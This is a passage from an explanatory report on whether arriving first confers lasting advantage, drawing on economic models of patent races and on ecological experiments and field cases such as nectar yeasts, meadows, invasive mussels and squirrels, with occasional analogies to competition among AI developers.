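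Arthur's result depends on increasing returns continuing for long enough. It also depends on nobody owning either technology, which matters when the competitors are firms, because a firm that had fallen behind might cut its technology's price or give it away to early buyers. Lock-in to one technology also need not make its inventor dominant, because many firms might sell it. Buyers in the basic model don't consider what others will choose later. Arthur notes that expectations about those choices can strengthen lock-in, since people may choose a technology simply because they expect it to win.

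### Why a monopolist might pay to stay ahead, or fail to

A leading firm can also try to keep its lead by inventing the next product or process itself. Whether it will try harder than a newcomer depends on what each stands to gain. Suppose a monopolist makes a product for $10 a unit, and at a price of P dollars it sells 14 − P thousand units a year. Its most profitable price is $12, which earns it $4,000 a year. Now suppose it and one potential entrant are both trying to patent a cheaper process.

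| Yearly profit or gain | New process costs $8 a unit | New process costs $4 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, before anyone has the patent | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Monopolist, if it wins the patent | $9,000 | $25,000 |
| Monopolist, if the entrant wins | $0 | $0 |
| Entrant, if it wins the patent | $8,000 | $25,000 |
| Monopolist's gain over no invention | $5,000 | $21,000 |

With the $8 process, the entrant could earn at most $8,000, because it would have to charge just under $10 to keep the old monopolist out. If the monopolist won the process instead, it would face no such competition and could charge $11, leaving it $9,000 better off than if it lost. Because the monopolist has more to gain than the entrant, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that it may outspend a newcomer to protect its position. It might do so even if it were worse at research. If it had to spend $1.10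 to match each dollar the entrant spent, it could match the full $8,000 for $8,800 and still come out ahead.

Their argument assumes that whoever spends more is certain to get the patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, identified another assumption, that the winner cannot sell the patent afterwards. If the winner can sell it, an entrant that is better at research always wins the patent race and can then sell the patent to the monopolist, to whom it is worth more. The product market may remain a monopoly, but the monopolist has to buy its lead from the entrant.

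Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, reached a different result by treating discovery as uncertain. Spending more then only raises a firm's chance of succeeding early, and for some time neither firm may succeed. The monopolist keeps earning $4,000 a year in the meantime, so its own invention would partly replace income it already has. The entrant has no such income to lose, so it has more reason to hurry. Economists call this the replacement effect, and Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, traces it to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work.

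This matters most for a radical invention. If the new process costs $4 a unit, its owner's preferred price is $9, which is below the unit cost of the old process. Economists call such an invention drastic. The old monopolist can no longer hold down the entrant's price, so the patent earns $25,000 for either firm. The monopolist therefore has no extra reason to win, but the new profits would still replace its existing ones. As a result, it invests less than the entrant and is more likely than not to lose its place. With the $8 process, the two effects work against each other, and either could be stronger.

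In Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, the contest repeats. Each winner has a monopoly only until the next, better invention, and a more inventive challenger soon overthrows it. ("Radical" has another meaning in research on organisations, as Wu, Wan and Levinthal explain: an innovation that makes a firm's existing skills obsolete. An invention could do this without being drastic in the economist's sense.)

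All these results also assume that the winner can keep others from using the invention. Gilbert points out that patents give little protection in many industries. If several firms can make the same discovery independently and none can license it, each benefits only by using it on its own output. A saving of $2 a unit is worth $200,000 to a firm that makes 100,000 units and $20,000 to one that makes 10,000, so the larger firm has more reason to invest.

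### When a small lead makes rivals give up

A leader might not have to outspend its rivals if they quit simply because it is ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when this would happen. In their first model, two firms do research at the same fixed pace, but one starts slightly earlier. The more experience a firm has, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any moment. The prize is large enough to reward one firm, but not two if both keep going to the end.

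The follower drops out at once, even though it could still win by luck and its chance might be almost as good as the leader's. If both firms continued, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in worthwhile whatever its rival did. The follower would then expect to lose money by continuing and would have to quit. Since both firms can foresee this, the follower has no reason to begin. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption because any head start is enough, and ε is the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

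This depends on the follower being unable to leapfrog the leader, meaning to become the firm with the better prospects. In a second model, research has two stages, and the follower may get lucky and complete the first before the leader does. The follower then becomes the favourite, and the former leader may give up. This possibility can keep the follower in the race for some time, unless its initial disadvantage is too great.

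Secrecy can also allow leapfrogging. In the third model, a firm can move one step towards the discovery in each period, or two steps at more than double the cost. Neither firm sees what the other is doing until the period is over. If the leader is one step ahead and takes a single step, a follower that takes two will draw level. So the leader sometimes takes two steps, and the follower sometimes stays in the race. A follower that is two or more steps behind can't catch up in one period, so it quits. If the firms see each other's progress sooner, the largest gap that a follower will try to close is smaller, and with no delay a follower quits if it is behind at all.

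The first two models assume that the firms cannot both expect a profit from racing to the end. If the prize were large enough for both to expect one, the follower would have no reason to quit. In the third model, two firms that are level and close enough to the discovery can both expect a profit. A larger prize in that model makes a follower one step behind willing to compete over a longer stretch of the race, but a follower two or more steps behind still quits. A small lead also gives no advantage if past research does not improve the chance of success today, as several earlier models assumed. To apply the theory to AI developers, one would need to know whether the prize could support several of them and how long each could hide its progress.

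### How fast the market moves

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla (2005, 2007), as summarised by Lieberman and Montgomery, proposed that the value of going first depends on how quickly the technology and the market change. When both change slowly, as with Scotch tape, a pioneer that has one of the four sources of advantage can expect to keep it. When the market grows fast but the technology changes slowly, as with sewing machines, the pioneer also has a good chance of a lasting lead, but it must have the factories and distribution to serve each new group of customers before a competitor does.

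Fast technological change is much harder on the pioneer. When technology moves faster than the market, as with digital cameras, Suarez and Lanzolla expect little advantage from going first in the short or long term. When both move fast, as with personal computers, a pioneer may profit from getting in and out quickly but is unlikely to hold its position. A patent or a well-guarded secret can stop rivals from copying the pioneer's product, but it does much less to stop them from selling a better one.

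This danger is greatest where customers agree on what "better" means. If nearly everyone wants the faster machine, a faster rival can take the whole market, but if tastes differ, the pioneer can keep the customers who prefer its product. The framework is a rough guide, since it gives no measure of "fast" or "slow". It also treats the pace of change as a condition that all firms face, so it does not cover a leader whose product speeds up only its own research.

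Lieberman and Montgomery observe that technology often changes more slowly as a market matures, so later entrants can keep an advantage more easily than the pioneer could.

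## Ecological experiments that change the order of arrival

In theory, early arrival can decide which species survives or make no difference. Experiments show how often each happens. Ecologists introduce one species first in some habitats and the other first in others, and they usually add both at the same time in a third group as a control. The control shows which species does better when neither has a head start. Comparing it with the other habitats shows whether arriving first helps the early species, hurts the late one, or both.

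Timing can also distort the comparison. A species that arrives two days late has two fewer days to grow before the count, so it would be scarcer even without a rival. To account for this, some experimenters also introduce each species alone on the late date, while others add a second control in which every species arrives late.

### Yeasts in flower nectar

Much of the most detailed evidence comes from the sticky monkeyflower, a shrub of California and Oregon. Each flower lasts seven to ten days, and its nectar is sterile until hummingbirds bring in yeasts and bacteria. A small plastic tube holding less than a drop of nectar imitates the flower reasonably well.

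In *Phylogenetic relatedness predicts priority effects in nectar yeast communities*, Peay, Belisle and Fukami (2012) tested six yeast species that make up most of those found in the flowers. They put 200 cells of one species into a tube, added 200 cells of another two days later, and counted both on the fifth day. They tried every pair in both orders, for 30 combinations, and repeated each five times.

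The yeast species that arrived first was hardly affected by the second, while most latecomers ended far below the density they reached alone. *Metschnikowia koreensis* and *M. reukaufii* each excluded the other completely when it arrived first. But two of the six species, which grew poorly in nectar, could not exclude any rival even with a two-day lead. High density did not always keep rivals out either, as *Candida rancensis* invaded *M. kunwiensis*, which could reach more than 20,000 cells per microlitre.

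Yeasts that arrived late did worst where a close relative had already settled. Relatedness accounted for 42% of the variation in how badly they did, and for 47% when Peay and colleagues left out the two yeasts that grew poorly. They explain this with Darwin's suggestion that close relatives compete hardest because they need the same things. However, a direct measure of how similarly two yeasts grew and fed accounted for only 22% of the variation, so relatedness may have reflected needs that the researchers did not measure.

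Rachel Vannette and Tadashi Fukami looked for better predictors by dividing a species' niche into three parts. Overlap is how much two species use the same resources, impact is how much the early species changes the habitat, and requirement is how sensitive the late species is to those changes. *Multiple niche components predict the strength of priority effects* (Vannette and Fukami, 2013) gave early results for yeasts in four artificial nectars. Overlap explained 23% of the variation in the strength of priority effects, impact 11% and requirement 6.7%. The harshness of the nectar explained another 5.8%, and the effects were weaker in harsh nectar. Even added together, these figures leave more than half of the variation unexplained.

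According to Stanford University's *Niche-based predictions*, a summary of research from Fukami's laboratory, the three parts together predict the strength of priority effects twice as well as relatedness does. The 2014 paper behind that summary, Vannette and Fukami's *Historical contingency in species interactions*, makes a slightly different comparison in its abstract, reporting that niches can be twice as predictive when separated into components. Either way, a head start seems to matter most against a rival that needs the resources the first arrival uses and poorly tolerates the changes the first arrival makes.

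These results come from one research group and mostly from one shrub, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. *Priority effects drive strain-level community composition of honeybee gut microbiota* reports that 17 of 19 bacterial strains colonised fewer bees when they arrived late. Several latecomers almost disappeared, while one strain of *Lactobacillus apis* was barely affected.

### When the better competitor gets in anyway

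A latecomer that is scarce on the fifth day may still be increasing, and could eventually win. Grainger and colleagues therefore used the competition model's test of whether a few newcomers can increase in a habitat that is already full. They grew four nectar yeasts alone for 48 hours, added a second species to each tube, and counted again 48 hours later. They used six nectars, combining two sugar levels with three acidity levels, and repeated every combination eight times.

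For each yeast they calculated its sensitivity to a rival:

S = 1 − (growth rate when invading / growth rate alone)

A sensitivity of 0.4 means the rival reduces the newcomer's growth by 40%, so the newcomer still increases. If the sensitivity is above 1, the newcomer's population shrinks. The two sensitivities correspond to α₂₁/α₁₁ and α₁₂/α₂₂ in the competition model, so their product is the square of the niche overlap ρ. Dividing the larger by the smaller gives the square of the fitness ratio f.

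Suppose two yeasts have sensitivities of 0.9 and 2.4. Then ρ is about 1.47 and f about 1.63, and the less sensitive yeast wins in either order. If a change in the nectar makes the sensitivities 1.2 and 1.8, f falls to about 1.22 and neither yeast can invade the other, so the first to arrive wins. ρ is still about 1.47, which means that on average the two species suppress each other no more strongly than before.

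When Grainger and colleagues raised the nectar's sugar concentration from 20% to 40%, the yeasts became more equal competitors and priority effects became more likely, with no detectable change in niche overlap. Making the nectar less acidic reduced niche overlap and, more weakly, fitness differences, so the overall likelihood of priority effects did not clearly change.

In 13 of 32 usable combinations of yeasts and nectars, whichever species arrived first won. In the other 19, the better competitor won regardless of the order of arrival. No pair could coexist. These counts are uncertain, because only 14 of the 32 results were statistically clear. The four yeasts had the same competitive ranking in every nectar. A weaker yeast never invaded a stronger one, but with a head start it could sometimes keep the stronger one out.

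Nectar also seems to favor first arrivals unusually strongly. Niche overlap was above 1 in 29 of the 32 combinations (91%), compared with an average of 17% that Grainger and colleagues found in earlier research on other species. Even in nectar, the better competitor won more often than the first arrival. This suggests that a leading AI developer whose position holds rivals back may still lose to a clearly better rival.

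It is less clear how the first yeast kept the second one out. Peay and colleagues found that yeasts consumed amino acids but almost no sugar, and Dhami (2016) considers this loss of amino acids a plausible explanation for priority effects in nectar. But Grainger and colleagues replaced some of the nectar every day, which should have restored some of the amino acids, and in a separate test even large doses of amino acids reversed few of the priority effects. They suggest that the early yeast may instead change the mix of amino acids or release toxins.

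The protection that comes from arriving first may also depend on stable conditions. *Environmental variability counteracts priority effects to facilitate species coexistence* (Tucker and Fukami, 2014) found that a variable environment weakened priority effects among nectar microbes and helped them coexist.

### Acid nectar, and rivals that learn to live with it

The mechanism is clearer for the nectar bacteria that suppress yeast with acid. In *Wide-ranging consequences of priority effects governed by an overarching factor* (2022), Callie Chappell and colleagues surveyed 1,152 monkeyflowers at 12 sites along about 200 kilometres of coast. Either yeasts or bacteria dominated many of the flowers, and the two were abundant together less often than chance would predict. Neither the distance between plants nor the climate explained the pattern. The survey alone could not rule out that some flowers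 had nectar that suited bacteria and others had nectar that suited yeast.

The researchers introduced the most common bacterium, *Acinetobacter nectaris*, and the most common yeast, *M. reukaufii*, into artificial flowers two days apart. After five days, whichever arrived first had strongly suppressed the other. The bacteria lowered the nectar's pH to about 3. At that acidity, the yeast grew poorly if it started from a few cells, but not if it started from many. The acid therefore held back small groups of newly arrived yeast but did not displace a large established population.

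Chappell and colleagues then asked whether the yeast could evolve resistance. They moved yeast into fresh nectar three times a week for 60 days, about as long as a flowering season. Four separate populations lived in normal nectar, four in acidified nectar, and four in nectar that bacteria had already altered. Yeast from the acidified or altered nectar later suffered less than yeast from normal nectar when bacteria arrived first.

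(In this last test, the researchers gave one species a much larger starting population instead of an earlier start. They were therefore testing resistance to greater numbers, which is only part of what early arrival can bring.)

The more resistant yeasts seemed to grow slightly worse in normal nectar without bacteria, though the evidence was borderline. In Wittmann and Fukami's theory, two mutually hostile species can survive in the same region only if resistance has a drawback like this, but Chappell and colleagues call applying that theory to real flowers highly speculative. The experiment shows that a few weeks of constant exposure can weaken a first arrival's advantage. Yeast in real flowers would meet bacteria less consistently, so resistance might evolve more slowly.

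Evolution can also make the order of arrival matter more. Stanford University's *Evolutionary dynamics* describes a 2007 experiment in which small differences in immigration history completely changed how far bacteria diversified into new types. If an immigrant fills a niche early, the residents' descendants have less opportunity to evolve into it. The same laboratory later found that such effects were particularly strong when immigrants were poorly adapted to the new habitat. This fits the simulations in which the first arrival used its lead to adapt.

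### Giving the weaker species the head start

*Specific sequence of arrival promotes coexistence via spatial niche pre-emption* (2022), an experiment on spider mites, suggests that a weaker competitor with a head start may coexist with a stronger one rather than take over. The mites *Tetranychus evansi* and *T. urticae* both feed on tomato leaves, and *T. evansi* is usually the stronger competitor.

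The researchers put 20 adult females into each box, varying the proportion of each species and introducing them either together or with one species 48 hours ahead. They set up ten boxes for each arrangement and counted the females on every leaf after two generations, or about four weeks. They then fitted a competition model to the counts to predict the longer-term outcome.

The model predicted that *T. evansi* would eliminate *T. urticae* if *T. evansi* arrived first or both arrived together, but that both would survive if the weaker *T. urticae* arrived first. Early *T. urticae* occupied some of the younger, more nutritious leaves and pushed *T. evansi* towards worse ones, which made the two species almost equal competitors. The researchers also tested whether the early mites were changing the plant's defences and concluded that this did not explain the result.

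Here the order of arrival changed how strongly the species affected each other, so it could turn exclusion into coexistence. Zou and Rudolf call this kind of effect trait-based. The head start helped the weaker species survive without making it dominant. But two generations are too few to observe lasting coexistence, and the model predicted it by only a narrow margin, so a small error in the model could have changed the result.

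Another pair of mites gave a similar result on bean plants. *Colonization Priority of Spider Mites Modulates Antioxidant Defense of Bean Plants* reports that *T. urticae* and a weaker competitor, *T. ludeni*, coexisted when *T. ludeni* colonised the plant first. When *T. urticae* arrived first or the two arrived together, *T. urticae* was likely to exclude *T. ludeni*. *T. urticae* had been the weaker competitor in the earlier experiment, which used a different rival and host plant.

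Early arrival can also change which species are the strongest competitors. *Priority effects can be explained by competitive traits* reports an experiment in which the strongest plants were a mixture of grasses, legumes and other broad-leaved plants when they arrived together, but were all legumes when they arrived in sequence. Plants that arrived late often almost disappeared. A species that does well when all arrive together may therefore not be the one that benefits most from arriving first.

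### How long the effect lasts

The nectar experiments ended within days, so they cannot show whether a lead lasts for years. Ecologists have mostly used grasslands to study that question. Van Steijn, Kardol and colleagues (2026) followed 20 meadow species, ten that germinated quickly and ten that germinated slowly, at two sites in Sweden from 2021 to 2024 (*Germination speed modulates priority effects*).

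Each site had 20 plots of 70 square metres. The researchers sowed the fast group three weeks before the slow group in five plots, and reversed the order in another five. In the other ten, they sowed all the species together, five plots on the early date and five on the late one. They could then compare the species sown early or late in the first ten plots with plants sown on the same date in the other ten.

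They measured the effect on each species as

(abundance with staggered sowing − abundance with simultaneous sowing) / (sum of the two)

If a species was found at 10 sampling points after late sowing and at 30 in the matching control, it scored −0.5. A score of zero meant no effect, and −1 meant the species survived only in the control.

The slow group benefited from going first at both sites, and the benefit grew over the four years. It was much larger at the northern site, which has a shorter growing season but more productive plots. The fast group also benefited there, but only in the first year. Arriving late did increasing harm in the north, especially to the slow group, but almost none in the south. After four years, the northern plots sown first with slow species still had a different mix of plants from all the others, while in the south the order of sowing had little effect on the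 overall mix.

A likely reason is that the fast group did not need the help. When the researchers sowed everything at the same time, the fast group became dominant at both sites. Giving the slow group a head start removed this dominance in the north and greatly reduced it in the south. Van Steijn and colleagues conclude that an early start matters most to weaker competitors, although they note that studies of invasive plants have found that strong competitors suffered badly when they arrived late.

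They also sowed some species nine times as densely as others, and found few effects of density, none of them consistent. This doesn't show that numbers are unimportant. In one thinly sown species 80% of the seeds germinated, while in a densely sown one only 10% did. At 30 and 270 seeds per square metre, that would give almost the same number of seedlings, 24 and 27.

A longer head start does not always have a larger effect. In dry, acidic grassland, Alonso‐Crespo, Temperton and colleagues (2025) gave some groups of plants a six-week lead. The mix of species and their productivity depended more on the time since sowing and the weather at the start than on the order of arrival. However, sowing legumes or other broad-leaved plants first did produce deeper roots.

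Older field experiments suggest that a head start can last for some species in a community but not for others. When ecologists gave native grasses or broad-leaved plants a one-year lead, both groups benefited in the first years. After six to eight years, some species survived only where they had gone first, others remained common regardless of which group had gone first, and some had died out everywhere. The grasses kept a strong advantage over the broad-leaved plants when they went first, but the broad-leaved plants did not keep theirs. In another experiment, some meadow species were still more common after 20 years in plots where researchers had sown them than in adjacent plots where they had not. The plots differed in the amount of seed as well as the timing of arrival, so this is weaker evidence for a lasting head start.

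In *A test of priority effect persistence in semi-natural grasslands*, Helsen removed groups of plants from developing grassland to test whether the effects of early arrival persist. The same species recolonised almost completely, which Helsen takes as a sign that early arrivals might influence a community long after their removal. But those species might also have been best suited to the site, whatever their original order of arrival.

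### How long a lead has to be

Most of these experiments cannot show how long a head start would have been enough. Zou and Rudolf compiled 268 experimental studies of priority effects. In 46 of them, researchers used substitutes for arrival time, such as different starting numbers. Of the other 222, only 58 tested a range of intervals between arrivals. The rest compared early, late or simultaneous arrival.

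Researchers who test only one interval between arrivals can learn that a two-day lead works, but not whether two hours would have been enough, or whether the benefit rises steadily with each extra day or jumps once the early species has a large enough majority. The review *Priority effects and ecological restoration* found 43 experiments that varied the order of arrival, and concluded that even small delays can change which species a community contains. It supports the claim that short leads can matter, but gives no general minimum lead that could be converted into months for an AI developer.

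The leads in these experiments differed greatly when measured in generations. In Peay and colleagues' tubes, a yeast that grew from its first 200 cells to the usual maximum density had doubled about nine times. Nectar yeasts could generally reach that density in a tube of this size within two days, so the resident population could be hundreds of times larger than a latecomer's. In the Swedish meadows, three weeks gave plants time to germinate and take up space but not to produce another generation.

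Zou and Rudolf found a similar divide across the field. Of the 257 studies whose duration they could compare in generations, 109 lasted one generation or less and 121 lasted more than five. The shorter studies mostly followed plants, fish, amphibians and other slow breeders, and measured how early arrival affected individuals. The longer studies mostly followed microbes and other fast breeders, and measured which populations survived, usually without checking whether individual traits had changed. Only 11 studies followed land plants for more than five generations.

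## Field evidence: invaders, successors and long-standing residents

Native species have often held a place for thousands of years and still lost it to a newcomer. Red squirrels settled in Britain about 12,000 years ago, at the end of the last Ice Age. They were the only squirrels there until people began releasing grey squirrels from North America in 1876, according to *Red squirrel* (2018) from APHA, the government's animal health agency. Great Britain now has an estimated 2.7 million greys (Forestry Commission, 2026). Reds in the UK have fallen from a peak of about 3.5 million to roughly 287,000, according to UK Squirrel Accord's *Red squirrel conservation*.

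Cases like this are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that arriving first is enough to protect a species, because a 12,000-year head start did not protect this one.

### How well residents resist

Biotic resistance is the ability of resident species to hold back invaders. *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (Levine, Adler and Yelenik, 2004) combined the results of earlier research on invading plants. Resident species made individual invaders significantly less likely to establish, and plant-eating animals did this as effectively as competing plants. But there was little evidence that residents had ever repelled an invasion completely. Levine and colleagues concluded that residents mostly limit how abundant an invader becomes once it has established.

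Strong resistance from resident species can fail to stop an invasion because a successful plant produces so many offspring. Suppose each invading plant would leave 50 surviving offspring on bare ground. If the residents kill 90% of them, five survive for each parent and the invasion continues more slowly. The residents would have to kill more than 98% to stop it.

Resistance also depends on which residents are left. *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions* (Parker, Burkepile and Hay, 2006) combined 63 field experiments on more than 100 exotic plant species. Native plant-eaters suppressed the exotic plants, while exotic plant-eaters made them more abundant, probably because plants are most vulnerable to animals they have never had to evolve defences against. Exotic plants therefore benefit when exotic animals replace native ones.

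Invaders can become first arrivals themselves. Stroud and colleagues describe how damage to native vegetation lets an invader establish itself, after which it can keep the natives from returning. *Lespedeza cuneata*, an invasive legume in North American prairies, strongly suppresses several native plants in this way.

### Zebra mussels and quagga mussels

The zebra mussel and the quagga mussel are closely related invaders of North America. Biologists confirmed zebra mussels in Lake Erie in 1986 and quaggas in 1989. Zebra mussels were common across the Great Lakes by 1993, while quaggas spread more slowly. *Larger lakes are hit harder and longer by Dreissena invasion* (Karatayev, Karatayev and colleagues, 2026) compiles the dates and average weights of both species, in grams of mussel per square metre of lake bottom.

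| Lake | Zebra mussel first recorded | Zebra mussel weight | Quagga first recorded | Quagga weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 1989 | 40 | 1990 | 377 |
| Michigan | 1989 | 12 | 1997 | 648 |
| Huron | 1989 | 15 | 1997 | 184 |

The zebra mussel figures come from the 1990s and 2000, and most of the quagga figures come from later surveys. Huron's zebra mussel figure is from 2000 alone, when quaggas had already been there for three years, so it may understate the peak. *Lake Michigan Benthos Survey Cooperative Science and Monitoring Initiative 2021* (Burlakova and Karatayev, 2023) reports quaggas at 98% of the 114 stations sampled in Lake Michigan and no zebra mussels at any of them.

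A much longer lead did not help zebra mussels either. They reached Lake Balaton in Hungary in 1932, 76 years before quaggas did. Karatayev and colleagues studied 18 lakes in North America and Europe, all of which zebra mussels had colonised first. Quaggas later invaded 14 of them, including Balaton, and outcompeted the zebra mussels in all 14.

*Zebra or quagga mussel dominance depends on trade-offs between growth and defense* (Rudstam and Gandino, 2020) lists several advantages that quagga mussels have over zebra mussels. Quaggas use less energy, survive starvation better, reproduce in colder water, can live on soft mud and grow better when food is scarce. Both species filter algae from the water, so a lake full of zebra mussels has less food, which hurts the zebra mussels more than the newly arrived quaggas.

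Quaggas could also build up their numbers where zebra mussels had never lived. In deep lakes, zebra mussels mostly keep to the warm shallows, while quaggas can cover the whole bottom. About 20 years after quaggas reached the Great Lakes, 83–93% of them by weight were in the cold, deep zone. A large deep-water population releases more larvae, which have a better chance of settling any space that opens up in the shallows. Part of the quaggas' total therefore comes from new territory, so the table overstates how much they took from zebra mussels directly.

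The takeover took a long time to become visible. Rudstam and Gandino cite averages of 2.5 years for zebra mussels and 12.2 years for quaggas to reach their maximum after colonising a lake. In the three Great Lakes discussed above, quaggas took 20 to 28 years.

*Competitive Replacement of Invasive Congeners May Relax Impact on Native Species* reports that zebra mussels remained common in one part of the lower Great Lakes, the shallow western basin of Lake Erie. They have also reached many places that quaggas have not. By 2010 they had colonised 729 inland waters in the United States and Canada, while quaggas had colonised 43 North American water bodies, according to *Will the Displacement of Zebra Mussels by Quagga Mussels Increase Water Clarity*. A weaker competitor that spreads quickly can persist for as long as it keeps reaching new lakes before its rival does.

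In one lake, zebra mussels regained the lead. Quaggas in Onondaga Lake, New York, rose from less than 6% of the mussels by weight in 2007 to 82% in 2009. Then the round goby, a fish that eats mussels, arrived, and by 2016–2018 the quaggas' share had fallen to 11–20%. Rudstam and Gandino explain both changes by a trade-off. Quaggas put more energy into growth and less into defence, so they have thinner shells and a weaker grip on the bottom, which is an advantage only while predators are few. The zebra mussels recovered only as a share of the total, however, since the combined weight of the two species fell by about 80–90%. This is also only one lake, though Rudstam and Gandino predict the same elsewhere as the goby spreads.

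### Red squirrels and grey squirrels

People released grey squirrels in Britain about 30 times before 1930. Grey and red squirrels eat similar tree seeds and live in similar woods, and reds have invariably declined after greys colonised an area. Natural England's *England red squirrel recovery strategy* (2026) estimates that reds may have lost as much as 95% of their former range in Great Britain, and that 38,900 remain in England.

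Greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus they most probably brought from North America. It rarely makes them ill, but it kills most infected reds within about two weeks. Rushton, Lurz and colleagues (2005), in *Disease threats posed by alien species*, found that reds lost ground 17–25 times faster in Norfolk and Cumbria, where greys carried the virus, than in Scotland and Italy, where they did not. Those regions differ in other ways, such as their woodland, so the virus may not account for the whole difference. In Cumbria, greys gained an average of 119 square kilometres a year between 1993 and 2002, and reds lost 76.

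Grey squirrels can displace reds without the virus, but more slowly. *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* notes that the virus is absent from mainland Europe, and gives competition for resources as the cause of the reds' decline where greys have spread. In Italy, greys also pass on a parasitic worm that lowers the reds' survival. Howell, White and colleagues (2024), in *Immune interactions and heterogeneity in transmission drives the pathogen-mediated invasion*, ran a model from 2003 in which greys replaced reds in about 15 years by competition alone and about 7 years with the virus.

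The numbers in that model let us check whether arriving first should have helped the reds at all. A square kilometre of mixed, mostly broadleaf woodland can hold 60 reds or 80 greys. Each red reduces the room for greys by 0.61 of a grey, and each grey reduces the room for reds by 1.6 reds.

Grey squirrels win whichever species comes first. An arriving grey faces as much competition in a wood full of reds as it would from 37 greys. The wood can hold 80 greys, so the greys increase. An arriving red faces as much competition in a wood full of greys as it would from 128 reds, more than twice the number of reds the wood can hold, so the reds die out.

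The result is reversed in conifer forest, where a square kilometre can hold 23 reds but only 10 greys. The 23 reds take up the room of 14 greys, so greys cannot invade, while the 10 greys take up the room of only 16 reds, so reds can. In the model, reds therefore win in conifers because they compete better there, whichever species arrives first. Niche overlap is about 0.99 in both kinds of forest, just under the level of 1 above which arrival order could decide the winner.

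Conifers also protect red squirrels from squirrelpox. Howell and colleagues estimate that the virus needs at least 32 reds per square kilometre to keep circulating among them, so outbreaks fade away in conifer forest, where reds are sparser. But the refuge has to be large. In simulated landscapes that alternated conifer and mixed woodland in squares 2 kilometres wide, reds disappeared everywhere. With 5-kilometre squares, they survived in the conifers without the virus, but only in the corner blocks with it. In a single 10-kilometre block of conifers, they survived even with the virus, though in a smaller area. In the wild, reds have persisted near greys in large conifer plantations.

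Chantrey, Dale and colleagues (2014), in *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox*, counted squirrels from 2002 to 2012 in an area of the Merseyside coast where conservationists kept grey numbers down. During a squirrelpox outbreak, the red population fell by 87% between autumn 2007 and March 2009. Howell and colleagues report that it later returned to its earlier density at two of the sites. The reds were able to recover because there were few greys to move in. Chantrey and colleagues found little sign that greys directly slowed the reds' population growth, but this is a weak test of competition because there were so few greys.

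Predators may be helping red squirrels recover in Northern Ireland. The UK Squirrel Accord credits the recovery to conservation work and the return of the pine marten, a native predator.

### When pioneers give way to successors

Resident species can also lose their place without an invader from another continent. After a fire, a landslide or a retreating glacier clears the ground, one set of species usually replaces another over years or centuries. This process is called succession. In 1977 the ecologists Joseph Connell and Ralph Slatyer proposed three models of how it happens.

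In the facilitation model, only pioneers can live on the bare site, and they change it in ways that help later species, for example by building up soil. In the tolerance model, pioneers make little difference to whether later species can establish themselves. The later species grow more slowly but can survive on less light or food, and they eventually outlast the pioneers. In the inhibition model, whichever organism occupies a spot keeps all others out until it dies or is damaged.

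One way to tell the models apart is to remove the pioneers. Later species should then establish less successfully under facilitation, more successfully under inhibition, and about as well as before under tolerance. Different models can apply to different pairs of species at the same site. The mussels come closest to the tolerance model, since quaggas win partly by surviving on what zebra mussels leave. Stroud and colleagues note that facilitation occurs even among parasites. Early strains of powdery mildew on plantain leaves, for example, can help later strains infect a plant where they would otherwise be unlikely to establish.

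The inhibition model is the most favorable to first arrivals, but even under it pioneers may eventually lose their lead. Suppose that 20% of short-lived plants and 2% of long-lived ones die each year, and that each gap they leave is equally likely to go to either kind. The long-lived plants will eventually outnumber the short-lived ones ten to one, even if the short-lived pioneers started with every spot. The pioneers decline because they die more often and fill only half of the gaps, not because other plants push them out. Pioneers can keep their place only if their own offspring are more likely than others to fill the gaps they leave.

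### Colonists whose descendants kept the place

The best cases for a lasting head start come from isolated places. The Galápagos finches descend from a single colonising species and have evolved into seed-eaters, insect-eaters and other types whose roles unrelated birds would fill on a continent.

The finches fit the monopolization hypothesis, in which early colonists adapt and then shut out latecomers, but do not prove it. They have clearly adapted, but perhaps few other small land birds ever reached the islands to be shut out. Stroud and colleagues explain that such effects are hard to demonstrate in the field because researchers have to follow both the ecology and the evolution of a community and infer what happened long ago. In one attempt described by Stanford University, Fukami's laboratory applied ideas from its microbial experiments to New Zealand plants that had diversified over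 several million years. The laboratory's firmest evidence that adaptation causes the effect still comes from microbes, whose history researchers can repeat.

The fossil record comes closer to a removal experiment. After a mass extinction killed the last non-bird dinosaurs, birds and placental mammals rapidly evolved to fill roles that dinosaurs and their relatives had occupied. Some ammonoids, shelled marine relatives of squid, did much the same after an earlier mass extinction removed others. Palaeontologists take such bursts as a sign that the earlier residents had held the later ones back. If so, some residents kept their position for a very long time and lost it to a catastrophe before any competitor could replace them. This interpretation can't be tested directly, because we can't observe what would have happened without the catastrophe.

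### Why some residents hold on

Isolation seems to protect residents mainly by keeping rivals away. A remote island receives few colonists, usually in small numbers and often from very different surroundings. Shipping and deliberate releases remove that protection by bringing in species from other continents, sometimes repeatedly, which increases the chance that one of them will be a better competitor than the resident.

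Hundreds of species of cichlid fish evolved from a few ancestors in Lake Victoria in East Africa. Many of them disappeared after people introduced the Nile perch, a large predator, in the 1950s, although pollution also played a part. The cichlids had adapted to the lake and to one another, but not to a predator like the perch.

Time to adapt helps a species only if it adapts to the threat that eventually arrives. Red squirrels had thousands of years to adapt to British woods, but apparently no exposure to squirrelpox. Blood tests after the Merseyside outbreak suggested that only about 8% of exposed red squirrels survived infection. Likewise, an AI developer's long lead over its present rivals would be little evidence of how it would fare against a rival using a very different approach.

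The newcomer's superiority probably explains most of the contrast. Quagga mussels needed less food than the resident zebra mussels and could live in far more of the lake. Grey squirrels were better suited to broadleaf woods and carried a disease that harmed mainly red squirrels. Neither advantage held everywhere, as conifer forests and the round goby show, but where one did, no head start was long enough to make up for it. The island colonists may never have met a rival with such an advantage.

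### What field records leave out

Arrival order in nature is rarely random. Zebra mussels arrived first in all 18 lakes that Karatayev and colleagues studied, so those lakes provide no evidence of what happens when quagga mussels have the head start. Species that spread fast tend to arrive first, and the traits that make them fast may also make them weaker competitors. Some early species may therefore have been displaced because they competed poorly, even if arriving first helped them.

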